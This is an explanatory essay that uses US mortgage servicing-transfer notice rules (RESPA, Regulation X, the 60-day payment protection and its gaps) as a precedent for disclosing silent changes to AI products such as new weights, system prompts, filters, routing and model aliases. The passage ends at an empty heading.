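# Mortgage Servicing-Transfer Notices as a Precedent for Telling AI Users When a Model Changes

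## What changes when a mortgage is transferred and when an AI product is updated

A mortgage servicer collects a homeowner's monthly payments and manages the loan account. In the United States, the servicer is often not the company that made the loan, and it can change before the loan is paid off. This change, called a servicing transfer, also changes the payee, the party that must receive a payment for it to count. A borrower who hasn't heard about the transfer will keep paying the old servicer in full and on time, while the new servicer records a missed payment. Without legal protection, the borrower would then be delinquent, meaning behind on a required payment according to the party entitled to collect it. Federal law requires notice of the transfer and provides 60 days of protection for payments sent to the old servicer, but the protection has gaps.

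AI subscribers can face a similar surprise. The provider, the company that runs the AI model and sells access to it, can replace the model, rewrite its instructions, or reduce the computation it spends on each answer, all without changing the product's name or monthly price. If a task that used to work no longer does, the subscriber can't easily tell whether the product changed or the task was harder this time. App developers, the businesses that build their own products on a provider's model, can be in the same position, and they also have to answer to their own customers.

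In both stories, a person relied on an arrangement that someone else changed without telling them. The mortgage rules, including their gaps, may suggest how to protect people who use AI products when a provider changes the model, its settings or the usage terms (price, limits, permitted uses, data use) without notice. That depends largely on what changes in each case, and the changes are less alike than the two stories make them seem.

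### Who is who in a mortgage

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the federal rules for mortgage servicing. Its *What's the difference between a mortgage lender and a mortgage servicer?* defines the lender as the institution that originally loaned the money and the servicer as the company that sends the statements and handles the account day to day. The lender may keep the loan or sell it, often to a firm that pools many mortgages and sells investors securities backed by the payments. The Congressional Research Service's *Mortgage Servicing and Selected Policy Issues* (2025) also describes a guarantor, which agrees to absorb the loss if the borrower defaults.

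The servicer collects the borrower's monthly payment and sends the principal and interest to the loan's owner, the guarantee fee to the guarantor, the property tax to the local authority, and the insurance premium to the home insurer. If the borrower falls behind, the servicer also decides which relief to offer, within limits set by the owner, and handles any foreclosure.

The servicer does all this for the loan's owner. When the two are separate companies, the servicer generally has contractual commitments to the owner, according to the CFPB's *Mortgage Servicing Examination Procedures* (2026), but the borrower did not sign that contract. Lawyers disagree about whether the borrower has any contract with the servicer. *Mortgage Servicer Privity with Borrowers*, a post on the credit law blog Credit Slips, argues that the borrower does, because the servicer keeps a slice of the interest and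 the late fees and so holds part of the loan note, along with the lender's obligations. Readers of the post objected that a debt does not split so freely and that the servicer is better seen as the owner's agent. An AI subscriber has a clearer contract with the provider, having accepted its terms directly. The customer of an app developer is closer to the borrower, since the provider's contract is with the developer.

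### Why servicing changes hands

Mortgage servicers earn a small, steady fee. The Congressional Research Service puts the average at 0.25% of the outstanding balance a year, or $750 on a $300,000 loan. Servicers can also earn money on payments they have collected but not yet passed on, and they usually keep late fees. The right to this income is itself an asset, which firms bid for at auction and trade in a separate market from the loans.

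The value of a servicing right depends on how long the fee will last and how much work the loan will take. When interest rates fall, borrowers refinance, which ends the old loan and its fee. When borrowers default, the servicer's costs rise, and it may have to send investors payments it has not received. Firms differ in how much of this risk they want and why. According to the *Report on Nonbank Mortgage Servicing* (2024) from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, some lenders keep the servicing rights because a borrower who deals with them every month is more likely to refinance with them. Others want the income but leave the work to another firm. Mortgage investment trusts buy servicing rights partly as a hedge, because the fee lasts longer when borrowers repay slowly, which is when some of the trusts' other assets do badly.

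Regulation has also caused servicing rights to change hands. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made it more expensive for banks to hold large amounts of these rights, and banks began selling them in bulk in 2011. Nonbank companies held the rights on 4% of US mortgage balances in 2008 and 54% in 2022, according to FSOC. Many of them hire a subservicer, a contractor that collects the payments. In late 2023, subservicers handled about half of the balances for which nonbanks held the rights, up from about a quarter in 2015. A borrower's statement may therefore carry the name of a company that did not make the loan and owns neither the loan nor the right to service it.

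These reasons have nothing to do with the borrower, who has no say in the transfer. In April 2020, the CFPB announced guidance on servicing transfers, describing them as common and stating that consumers "do not have a choice" about them. Rohit Chopra, while director of the bureau, called borrowers "captive to a company they never chose to do business with", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Mortgage Servicers Added To Junk-Fee Naughty List*. A borrower who dislikes the new servicer can refinance, but that means taking out a new loan, possibly at a worse rate, and the new lender can also transfer the servicing.

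### What can change behind an AI product's name

An AI product includes more than a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release into three layers: the model, the system that surrounds it, and the surface through which a person reaches it, such as a chatbot or a developer's programming interface (API).

The bottom layer is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Further training changes the weights and so in effect produces a different model, whatever the provider calls it. Numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight, belongs to the same layer. Rounding the weights to fewer bits saves memory and money and can alter the answers. Companies that sell access to the same openly published model may run it at different precisions. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven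 hosting companies, including Groq, and found that only Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Most of the other parts sit in the system layer, and the provider can alter any of them with the weights untouched:

- The system prompt is the provider's standing set of written instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message. In January 2026 OpenAI used it to give one ChatGPT model a more conversational default personality, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record.
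- Safety filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that check what goes into the model and what comes out, and can block either. Microsoft's Azure service switches on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model can behave differently depending on where the customer bought it.
- Routing is the choice, made by software, of which model answers a given message. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT could pass a single emotional or sensitive message to a stricter model without notifying the user.
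- Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model may spend on a request before it answers. OpenAI periodically adjusts the default in ChatGPT, looking for a balance between quality and speed.

Abraham and Bucknall add the tools the model can use, the sources it searches, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes.

Limits and usage terms are separate from the technology. A provider can reduce the hours or messages a plan includes, raise the price, or forbid a use it previously allowed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write one usage policy for the whole service and do not tie it to a model version, so the policy can change even for a customer who stays on one version.

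Some changes to an AI product go unnoticed, and some harm no one. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made two of its models about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights. The changes that matter for the comparison with mortgages are what Abraham and Bucknall call silent updates, which materially affect what users get and are made without a disclosure that ties them to a named version and a date. An update is still silent if the provider says only that "responses are now better", but not if a dated notice names the version, even if hardly anyone reads it.

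### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

Providers already give developers some protection against unwanted change through the way they name their models. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own name or date. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Developers can pin a snapshot, which means they keep using it instead of following an alias.

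OpenAI's alias chat-latest stands for a model currently in use in ChatGPT, and the model can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the alias's launch on 5 May 2026 and five updates by the end of November, on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Each entry gives a date but doesn't name the version that the alias now stands for, so it provides only half of what the definition of a silent update requires. On the model's reference page, *Chat Latest*, OpenAI explains that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". In July 2026, however, the page's list of snapshots contained only chat-latest itself, so customers had no fixed version to lock in. OpenAI does warn developers that the model behind the alias will change, and recommends other models for products in regular use.

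Customers can't reliably tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while its successor, claude-sonnet-4-6, has the same form but is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says it is a common misconception that the newer names can switch to a different snapshot. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, five documented a name that customers could pin, and two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently stood for.

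Pinning also keeps only part of the product fixed, and only for a limited time. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change, occasionally with minor differences in behavior. Each snapshot also has its own retirement schedule. Pinning is still useful because it keeps the weights stable and gives developers more time before they have to switch models.

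The ordinary subscriber gets less than that. Seven of the nine providers ran both an API and a chatbot, and Abraham and Bucknall found none that disclosed which dated snapshot was answering in the chatbot. A subscriber may be able to pick a model family from a menu, but has no clear way to pick a version or check later which one gave a particular answer.

### Three kinds of change

It helps to sort all these events by what they alter for the person at the end of the line.

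| What changes | In a mortgage | In an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user deals with | A new servicer takes over, and payments must go to it | Another company buys the product and takes over the accounts |
| What the user receives | The servicer's staff, website or record-keeping gets better or worse | New weights, system prompt, filters, routing, reasoning effort or precision behind the same name |
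| What the user has agreed to | Owner and borrower renegotiate the interest rate or the length of the loan | A new price, limit, permitted use or rule about data |

One event can fall in two rows. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised the daily limits for voice conversations in ChatGPT and, in the same step, moved subscribers on its Go plan to a smaller voice model. That changed both the terms of the plan and what it delivered. The row can also depend on whose position one takes. If an app developer switches to another provider's model, the developer has a new company to deal with, but the app's customers still deal with the developer and may notice only that the answers are different.

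A servicing transfer changes where the borrower sends payments, but not the loan itself. Under the CFPB's *§ 1024.33 Mortgage servicing transfers*, the notice to the borrower must state that the transfer affects no term or condition of the loan except those directly related to its servicing. The balance, interest rate and repayment schedule stay the same. Service can suffer when a transfer goes wrong. The Congressional Research Service recounts that during the 2008 crisis, troubled borrowers' files frequently went missing on the way to a new servicer, which delayed their applications for relief. A typical AI update, by contrast, changes the product somewhat while the subscriber keeps paying the same company.

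## How the mortgage notice rule works, step by step

A statute and a regulation govern servicing transfers. The statute is section 6 of the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA), a 1974 law on home loans, and OpenJurist's *12 U.S.C. § 2605* gives its current wording. The regulation, § 1024.33 of the CFPB's Regulation X, implements the statute and adds to it. Besides the notice and the 60-day payment protection, they cover what the old servicer must do with payments it receives by mistake.

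In a hypothetical example, a borrower has an $1,800 mortgage payment due on the first of each month. The old servicer sells the servicing to an unrelated company, and the transfer takes effect on 1 March 2027.

### The complaints behind the 1990 law

By the late 1980s, servicing was changing hands often enough that Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *Home Ownership* (1989) reported in its subtitle that transfers were increasing and borrowers were worried. According to a summary reprinted by the bookseller BookLoop, GAO found that more servicers were crediting monthly payments late or incorrectly and making similar mistakes with the tax and insurance money they held for borrowers, and that documents were getting lost on the way to the new company. GAO could not establish how common these problems were, because regulators did not link servicing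 problems to transfers and no central office collected borrowers' complaints.

Congress nevertheless added the present section 6 to RESPA the next year, through section 941 of the Cranston-Gonzalez National Affordable Housing Act, which became law on 28 November 1990. It was responding to consumer complaints. *Mortgage Servicing Fast Facts* (1993), a Federal Trade Commission brochure, describes consumers who had too little warning of a transfer and then faced late fees and penalties they considered unfair.

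The 1990 law also required lenders to tell applicants what share of their loans they had transferred in recent years, in bands of roughly 25 percentage points. In 1996 Congress replaced this with a statement of whether the servicing may be transferred. A warning at the application stage can't include when to redirect a payment, or to whom, so the later notices matter more.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote the first regulations, an interim rule in April 1991 and a final one in December 1994. Congress later gave the authority to write them to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The regulation took most of its present form in the CFPB's *Mortgage Servicing Rules Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X)* (2013), which took effect on 10 January 2014.

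### Which transfers need a notice

By default, any sale, assignment or other transfer of servicing requires a notice, whatever the reason for it. HUD then had to decide how to treat corporate reorganizations that a borrower might never notice. Its test, set out in *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act, Section 6, Transfer of Servicing* (1994), was whether there was "a significant change of servicing that potentially affects the borrower".

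The regulation turns that test into a short checklist. The companies can skip the notice only if four things stay the same: the payee, the address for payments, the account number and the amount due. Even then, the transfer must be of one of these kinds:

- a transfer between affiliated companies
- a transfer that results from a merger or acquisition of servicers or subservicers
- a transfer between two master servicers (companies that hold the servicing right and leave the daily work to a subservicer) that keep the same subservicer

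If two servicers merge and give every borrower a new account number, they have to send a notice, even if the name and address on the statement stay the same. A sale between unrelated companies, as in the invented loan, always needs a notice. The checklist is easy to apply because all four items are facts the servicer already has on file, and nobody has to judge whether the new company's service is better or worse.

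The rule also has an exception for the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages and sometimes takes over a loan it has insured. HUD reasoned that borrowers in the main program for these takeovers already knew who their new servicer would be, because they had to supply information to show that they qualified.

The CFPB generally left home equity credit lines and business loans out of the rule. It did extend the transfer rules to second mortgages, which HUD had exempted.

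### When the letters must go out

All the deadlines run from the effective date of the transfer, which the statute defines as the day a payment is first due to the new servicer. One commenter asked HUD to use the date in the contract between the companies instead, but HUD replied that the statute left it no choice. The statutory definition suits borrowers because the date they must start paying the new servicer matters much more to them than the date of the sale.

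| Step | Deadline | In the invented loan |
|---|---|---|
| Old servicer's notice | At least 15 days before the transfer | 14 February 2027 |
| New servicer's notice | No more than 15 days after the transfer | 16 March 2027 |
| Combined notice from both | At least 15 days before the transfer | 14 February 2027 |
| Either company's notice after a servicer's failure or dismissal for cause | No more than 30 days after the transfer | 31 March 2027 |

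These are calendar days. 14 February 2027 is a Sunday, so a careful servicer would mail the letter by the Friday before.

Requiring both companies to write makes sense because a borrower has good reason to distrust a letter from an unknown company that asks for the mortgage payment. A letter from the old servicer shows that the request is genuine, and the new servicer's letter then confirms that the transfer went ahead. The companies may send one combined notice instead if it meets the earlier deadline. HUD expected their sale contract to specify who sends it, and if a joint notice isn't feasible, both must write. A combined notice saves postage, but if it gets lost, the borrower won't get a second one.

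The law requires the companies to send the notice but doesn't require them to make sure the borrower gets it. As the CFPB explained in 2013, Regulation X treats a mailed document as delivered once it is mailed to the right address, whether or not it arrives. The right address is the one in the loan documents, unless the borrower has reported a new one in the way the servicer requires.

The CFPB had proposed that a letter to the "primary" borrower would be enough when a loan had several borrowers. Consumer groups pointed out that after a divorce, the primary borrower might have moved out while the other spouse kept paying, or might still live in the house while a court had ordered the other spouse to pay. The CFPB dropped the proposal, and the regulation now refers to the borrower's "address (or addresses)".

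Several consumers told the CFPB that 15 days was too short and asked for 30 to 45 days' warning from the new servicer. The CFPB kept the 15 days. It considered this long enough to change an automatic payment, and it saw little risk to anyone who failed to do so in time, because an on-time payment to the old servicer would not count as late for the first 60 days. The notice period therefore has to be judged together with the payment protection, since 15 days would be much harder to defend if borrowers could be charged a late fee the first time they paid the old servicer by mistake.

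#### When the servicer fails

The later deadline applies when the transfer follows the servicer's dismissal for cause, the start of its bankruptcy, or its takeover by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (for banks) or the National Credit Union Administration (for credit unions). The CFPB added takeovers by the credit union regulator in 2013 because it saw no reason to treat a failed credit union differently from a failed bank.

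In these cases the borrower may hear nothing until 30 days after the transfer. If the old servicer of the invented loan had gone bankrupt, the companies could have waited until 31 March, the day before the April payment was due, to write to the borrower. The March payment would already have been due, and the borrower would have had no reason to send it to anyone but the old servicer.

HUD thought Congress had eased the rules in such cases so that government agencies could protect the assets in their care and transfer the servicing in an orderly way. It also feared that the ordinary requirements could reduce the value of the servicing in a troubled sale. Those concerns are reasonable, but the eased rules give borrowers the least warning from the companies most likely to have disordered records. The payment protection matters most in these cases because it is the only part of the rule that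 can help borrowers before a letter arrives.

The borrower can also get the transfer notice at closing, when the loan is signed, if the servicing is due to move soon afterward. This satisfies both companies' deadlines.

### What the letters must contain

Both companies must give the same information, and the CFPB provides a model form. Each notice has to include:

- the effective date of the transfer
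- the new servicer's name and address, with a toll-free or collect-call number for questions
- the same details for the old servicer
- the date when the old servicer stops accepting payments and the date when the new one starts, which must be the same day or consecutive days
- any effect on optional insurance, such as mortgage life or disability cover, and what the borrower must do to keep it
- the statement that the loan's terms stay the same, apart from those tied to servicing

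For the invented loan, the old servicer could stop accepting payments on 28 February and the new one could start on 1 March. The rule leaves no gap in which neither company would accept the $1,800.

The exception in the last item can affect a borrower's monthly payment. The FTC gave the example of an escrow account, into which a borrower pays money each month for the servicer to use for property tax and insurance bills. If the mortgage contract specifically lets the borrower pay those bills directly, a new servicer can't demand an escrow account. If the contract doesn't address the question, or limits only what the old lender could do, the new servicer may be able to require one, and the borrower's monthly payment could go up. The statement in the notice would be accurate in both cases.

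The CFPB considered requiring a more detailed notice in 2013 and mostly decided against it. Consumer groups wanted each notice to show whether the borrower was up to date, what fees were outstanding, and a full payment history. They argued that many errors arise when records move between companies, and that a mistake over one or two payments can grow into a threat of foreclosure. The CFPB accepted that transfers cause such problems but thought that including details about each borrower would make the notices slower and more expensive to produce. It pointed to other rules it was adopting at the same time, including one on monthly statements. A borrower could compare the last statement from the old servicer with the first from the new one and see any discrepancy.

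That answer is only partly convincing, because the comparison works only for a borrower who keeps old statements and knows to look. Even that borrower can make it only after the transfer, when the mistake is already in the new servicer's records.

The CFPB also removed a paragraph about the borrower's right to complain, which HUD had required. Consumer groups said that the paragraph would fit on the back of the page at no extra postage. The CFPB preferred a short letter about the transfer, and wanted servicers to explain complaint procedures when borrowers were more likely to find them useful. It did improve the payment instructions in HUD's model form, which told borrowers to send payments to "your new servicer". The revised form has a space for the new servicer's name and payment address. But the CFPB declined to require instructions for paying online, because it didn't want to be too prescriptive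 and expected servicers to have their own reasons to explain how to pay.

The resulting letter gives borrowers the address for their next payment and the date the change takes effect. Almost all other details are in other documents.

### What happens to a payment sent to the old servicer

Suppose the borrower in the example gets the combined notice in time and sends the March payment to the new servicer. For the April payment, the borrower picks the old servicer by mistake from the bank's list of saved payees. The old servicer receives the $1,800 on 31 March, a day before it is due. On 1 April the new servicer's records show a missed payment.

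The 60-day payment protection covers this mistake. The period starts on the effective date itself, so it runs from 1 March to 29 April. If the old servicer receives a payment on time during that period, the new servicer may not treat it as late "for any purpose". It can't charge a late fee or report the April payment to a credit bureau as overdue. The borrower doesn't need a good excuse, so the protection applies even to someone who read the notice and forgot.

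The statute and the regulation define an on-time payment differently. The statute protects a payment that the old servicer receives "before the due date". The regulation covers payments received "on or before" that date, and it includes any grace period in the loan documents. If this borrower's loan allowed payment until the 15th without penalty, the old servicer could have received the $1,800 as late as 15 April under the regulation. A payment that reaches the old servicer too late, or after 29 April, is not protected.

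The new servicer may still contact a borrower about a missing payment, even if the borrower sent it on time and is fully protected. Other CFPB rules require servicers to try to reach a borrower by the 36th day of a delinquency and to describe the help available. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1024.33*, the official interpretation of the rule, this contact does not count as treating the payment as late. The CFPB reasoned that the new servicer often can't know why a payment is missing until it asks.

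#### Forward it or send it back

The 60-day protection prevents penalties, but it doesn't get the payment to the new servicer. Until 2014, the regulation did not tell the old servicer what to do with a misdirected payment. Many companies already passed such payments on, but the CFPB was concerned that others could claim they had no obligation to do so. The CFPB's 2013 rules require the old servicer to promptly either forward the $1,800 to the new servicer or return it to the payer and tell them which company should have received it.

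Consumer groups wanted forwarding to be compulsory because they feared that returned payments would cause confusion, extra fees, defaults and perhaps foreclosures. The CFPB kept both forwarding and returning as options. It argued that some borrowers might want the money back so that they could send it themselves, and that an old servicer might receive a payment from someone it couldn't match to the loan. It saw little danger in returning a payment because of the 60-day protection. But a borrower whose payment is returned has to notice that the $1,800 has come back and pay again, whereas forwarding may fix the problem before the borrower hears of it.

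The duty to forward or return payments begins on the day of the transfer and has no end date. An old servicer that receives a payment in June, after the 60 days are over, must still forward or return it promptly. The regulation does not define "promptly".

The CFPB makes the old servicer name the correct recipient because, it reasoned, a payment to the wrong company suggests that the transfer notice "did not achieve its intended purpose", so the person who paid needs to be told again. An AI provider gets no such clear sign when a user has missed an announcement, because the user's requests keep arriving at the same place as before.

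Both the old and new servicers need to attend to borrowers' automatic payments. Under the CFPB's *Mortgage Servicing* (2026) examination procedures, examiners check whether a servicer helps move these payments to the new servicer, so that borrowers don't miss a payment or pay twice.

### A separate notice when someone buys the loan

A borrower may also get a letter when the loan's owner changes, under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act (15 U.S.C. § 1641(g)). The new owner has 30 days after the sale to send it. According to the CFPB, this duty applies to a company that acquires legal title to more than one mortgage loan in any twelve-month period. The owner may have the servicer send the letter but remains legally responsible for it. A servicer that holds title only for administrative convenience does not count as an owner.

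The two notices are easy to confuse because the borrower reads in both that the mortgage has "moved". If an investor buys the example loan and leaves the servicing where it is, the borrower gets a letter from the new owner and keeps paying the same company. In the servicing sale of 1 March, the owner stays the same and the borrower gets only the servicing notices. If both changes happen together, the borrower could get three letters from three companies within a few weeks.

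One consumer suggested to the CFPB that the servicing notice also name the loan's owner. The CFPB refused because it thought the extra information could distract borrowers from the question of whom to pay. It noted that a borrower who wants to know the owner can ask the servicer, which generally has 10 days to answer.

### Why states can't require more

A state can't require 30 days' notice instead of 15. Under the statute, a servicer that follows the federal rules on the timing, content and delivery of the notice "shall be considered to have complied" with any state law that requires a similar notice. HUD explained in 1994 that mortgages and their servicing already traded in a national market, and that Congress wanted uniform standards so that companies could more easily sell the servicing of loans from different states. States may still require notices to others, such as insurers and tax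 authorities.

The regulation is worded more strongly. It declares state notice laws preempted, meaning federal law overrides them, and adds that "there shall be no additional borrower disclosure requirements". An organization of state bank regulators objected to this wording in 2013. In its view, Congress meant only that a servicer complying with the federal rule would also satisfy the state's rule. State law would still apply to a servicer that broke the federal rule, and state examiners could enforce it. The CFPB replied that HUD had used nearly the same language for years and that keeping it changed nothing.

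The regulators' reading seems closer to the words of the statute, which exempts a servicer from state law only if it complies with federal law. On either reading, however, a state cannot demand more than the federal minimum from a servicer that follows the federal rules.

### What is in force in December 2026

The statute and § 1024.33 are in force. The CFPB's July 2026 examination procedures still direct examiners to test compliance with the transfer rules by reviewing loans transferred within the previous year and evidence that the notices were sent.

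The CFPB's *Compliance Bulletin and Policy Guidance* (August 2014) describes how companies should prepare for a transfer, for example by testing whether their computer systems are compatible or by splitting a large transfer into smaller batches. It describes itself as non-binding. This bulletin and a 2020 bulletin on how servicers should handle records during a transfer both survived when the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and the July 2026 examination procedures still cite them. The list of withdrawn documents in the Federal Register (2025) does include a "Bulletin 2014-01", which is also the 2014 transfer bulletin's number, but the CFPB had used that number twice. The withdrawn bulletin is from February 2014 and covers companies that supply information to credit bureaus.

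In the same notice, the CFPB said it was reducing its enforcement to areas where a statute requires it, and pointed to the states and other federal agencies as alternatives. Borrowers can also sue for damages.

The CFPB is still changing Regulation X. The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reported that the agency's July 2026 agenda scheduled a final servicing rule for August. The rulemaking began with the CFPB's *Streamlining Mortgage Servicing for Borrowers Experiencing Payment Difficulties; Regulation X* (2024), and it concerns help for people who are struggling to pay, not the transfer notice. The agenda also moved a broader idea, repealing some or all of the "discretionary" servicing rules, to a list of long-term actions. The blog took this as a possible sign that the idea was losing favor.

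A repeal of that kind would affect some parts of the transfer rule more than others. The two notices, their deadlines and the 60-day payment protection are in the statute, so only Congress can remove them. The duty to forward or return a misdirected payment is only in the regulation. The CFPB created it in 2013 under the same powers it used for the rules it calls discretionary, and a later CFPB could remove it.

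## How a borrower can still be held delinquent, and what the borrower can recover

Under the U.S. Code's *Servicing of mortgage loans and administration of escrow accounts*, the 60-day payment protection begins on the effective date of the transfer, whether or not the borrower has heard about the transfer. No provision extends the period if the notice comes late or never comes, although a company that fails to send the notice breaks the law and may owe the borrower damages.

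### The third payment

Suppose neither company writes to the borrower with the $1,800 loan. The borrower's bank keeps paying the old servicer automatically, and each payment arrives on its due date.

| Payment due | Day of the 60-day period | Can the new servicer treat it as late? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 | No |
| 1 April 2027 | 32 | No |
| 1 May 2027 | 62 | Yes |

The period ends on 29 April, so it doesn't cover the May payment, which arrives two days later. Although the borrower has done nothing differently in May, the new servicer can now treat the loan as delinquent and charge any late fee the loan allows.

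The old servicer must still forward the May payment or return it, because that duty has no end date. If the $1,800 reaches the new servicer within the loan's grace period, the borrower owes no late fee. But getting it there in time depends on the old servicer, which no longer handles the account and has already failed to send one letter.

Most borrowers would learn of the transfer before May, from the new servicer's first monthly statement or its call about a missing payment. The borrower most at risk is one whose file contains an old address or phone number, because the new servicer takes over that file and its statements and calls may also fail to reach the borrower. Prompt forwarding can also delay the discovery. If the old servicer forwards the March and April payments within a day or two, the new servicer has no missing payment to call about, and the first sign of trouble may come when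 forwarding slows in May.

After a servicer's failure, a letter sent as late as 31 March is lawful, and half of the protection has gone by then.

A borrower whose notice is lost in the mail is even worse off. Mailing counts as delivery, so the borrower gets no extra days and has no claim for a missing notice.

The statute leaves unclear whether a payment stays protected after the 60 days end. It opens with "During the 60-day period" and then forbids late fees on payments that the old servicer received in time. This probably means that a payment received during the period stays protected afterwards. On a stricter reading, the new servicer only has to wait until the period ends, and could mark a missing April payment as late on 30 April. But it would be strange for Congress to protect a payment for four weeks and then allow a penalty for it. The first reading would also help a borrower whose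 May payment reached the old servicer early, on 28 April.

### Other payments the rule does not cover

A borrower who pays the old servicer after the grace period is late, just as they would be without a transfer. A borrower who pays neither servicer is also late, even with a good reason. The 60-day rule does not protect someone who gets a letter from an unknown company, suspects fraud and withholds payment until the old servicer confirms the change. That borrower would be safer if they kept paying the old servicer in the meantime.

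The rule also doesn't protect a borrower who falls for a real fraud and pays an impostor, since the impostor is not the old servicer. In some cases, it doesn't protect a borrower whose loan moves twice. If the new servicer in the example sold the servicing again on 1 May, a second 60-day period would begin that day, but it would only cover payments sent to the second company. A borrower who had missed both transfers would still be paying the first company, so the second period would not cover those payments.

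Errors can happen even when the borrower is careful. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Servicing Transfer Process*, detailed account records typically do not move from one company to the other at the moment the transfer takes effect, and payments may already be in transit.

### Loans and companies outside the rule

Borrowers are unlikely to make a mistake when a transfer is exempt from notice because nothing about the payment changes. The exclusion of certain government bodies is more serious. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X)* (2011) excludes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation from its definition of a servicer when the agency handles the assets of a failed bank. It also excludes several others, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, when they take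 over after a servicer's bankruptcy or dismissal for cause. A body that is not a servicer does not have to send a transfer notice. The payment protection is also hard to apply to it, because the statute describes a payment that went to one servicer when another should have received it.

The rule also covers only a "federally related mortgage loan". Most home loans from banks and mortgage companies qualify, but the regulation leaves out:

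- loans mainly for business, commercial or farming purposes
- construction loans and other temporary financing, unless they can become permanent loans or meet certain other conditions
- loans on vacant land, unless the borrower will use the money to put a home there within two years
- many private loans, such as one from a relative, because the definition mostly depends on a federally regulated or insured lender, a federal housing program, a planned sale to a company such as Fannie Mae, or a lender that makes more than $1 million of home loans a year

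The CFPB excluded home equity lines of credit, which let an owner borrow repeatedly against the house, from the transfer rules in Regulation X. But the regulation's general definition of a federally related mortgage loan includes loans secured by a second claim on the home and does not mention credit lines. A borrower who paid the wrong company on such a line would have to argue from the statute alone, and could not count on the regulation's grace period or its requirement that the company forward or return the payment.

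### An on-time payment can still go missing

The federal protection determines whether a payment counts as late, but not whether the borrower still owes the money. Suppose the old servicer goes bankrupt in April while holding the March and April payments, $3,600 in all. The new servicer can't charge late fees for those months, but the 60-day provision doesn't require it to credit the loan with money it never received. The old servicer has a duty to forward or return the payments, but that duty is of little use to the borrower if the company can't pay.

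Whether the borrower must pay the $3,600 again depends on older law about debts that change hands. The general rule for ordinary debts is section 9-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every state has enacted in whole or large part. New York's version, *Discharge of Account Debtor; Notification of Assignment; Identification and Proof of Assignment*, lets a debtor pay off the debt by paying the original creditor "until, but not after," the debtor receives notification that the debt has a new owner and that payment must go to that owner.

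If a shop owes a supplier $5,000 and the supplier sells the invoice to a finance company, the shop can safely pay the supplier until it receives that notification. The finance company then has to recover the money from the supplier. The shop may also ask for reasonable proof of the sale and keep paying the supplier until the proof arrives. This protects a shop that receives a suspicious letter, while the mortgage rule leaves borrowers to deal with that problem themselves. Any different rule for consumers overrides this section, but some consumer laws are much the same. The Maine Revised Statutes' *Notice of assignment*, for example, lets a consumer pay the original creditor until a clear notification arrives.

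### Why mortgage notes were different

A mortgage borrower usually signs a promissory note, a written promise to repay the loan. A note that meets certain technical conditions is negotiable, meaning it can pass from one holder to the next somewhat like money. The borrower on a negotiable note must pay the person entitled to enforce it, usually whoever possesses it. *Application of the Uniform Commercial Code to Selected Issues* (2011), by the Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code, explains that this person need not own the note. Under the traditional rule, if a borrower paid the previous holder after the note was transferred, the new holder could demand the money again.

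The New Mexico Supreme Court applied that rule in *Hayden v. Speakman* (1914), where a buyer of mortgaged land paid the original lender after the note had passed to someone else. The court decided that its earlier opinion in the case was wrong and that the new holder was protected. The holder did not have to record the assignment in the land records or tell anyone about it. The court thought a careful payer would insist on seeing the note before paying.

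A Kansas court called the rule "familiar" in *Allen v. Waddle* (1922). One of two innocent parties had to bear a loss caused by a loan company's misconduct, and the court had to weigh the rule against a kind of state statute that the earlier decisions had not involved. The Kansas Statutes' *Assignments not recorded; whom mortgagor may pay* now protects the borrower. Until the new holder records the assignment, the borrower can pay the last creditor shown in the public record, and the payment counts.

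The traditional rule made more sense when a note was a short document that called for a single payment. The borrower could pay, take back the note and tear it up. A homeowner who makes 360 monthly payments can't ask to see the note each time. *How Negotiability Has Fouled Up the Secondary Mortgage Market* (Whitman, 2010) also found that the lender's side often could not have produced it. April Charney, a lawyer who defended about 300 foreclosures in Florida in 2008, estimated that 80% of the complaints came with a sworn statement that the note was lost.

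Even a lawyer may be unable to tell whether the traditional rule applies to a particular mortgage. In the standard Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac note, the borrower promises to tell the holder in writing about any early repayment. Another law professor, Ronald Mann, argued that this promise made the note non-negotiable. Whitman was not sure that Mann was right and found no court decision on the point, although lenders had used the form for millions of loans. Of 42 decisions from about twenty years in which negotiability mattered, only two analyzed it thoroughly. In most of the others, the court assumed that the note was negotiable.

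Whitman's main complaint was that negotiability often stops borrowers from using the original lender's fraud as a defense against a new holder. In at least ten of the decisions, the court rejected a fraud defense for that reason. Whitman proposed a one-sentence amendment that would make all notes secured by real estate non-negotiable. That would probably also solve the payment problem, because ordinary contract law would then apply, including the debtor's right to pay the old creditor until notified of the transfer.

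### The 2002 amendment and the states' own rules

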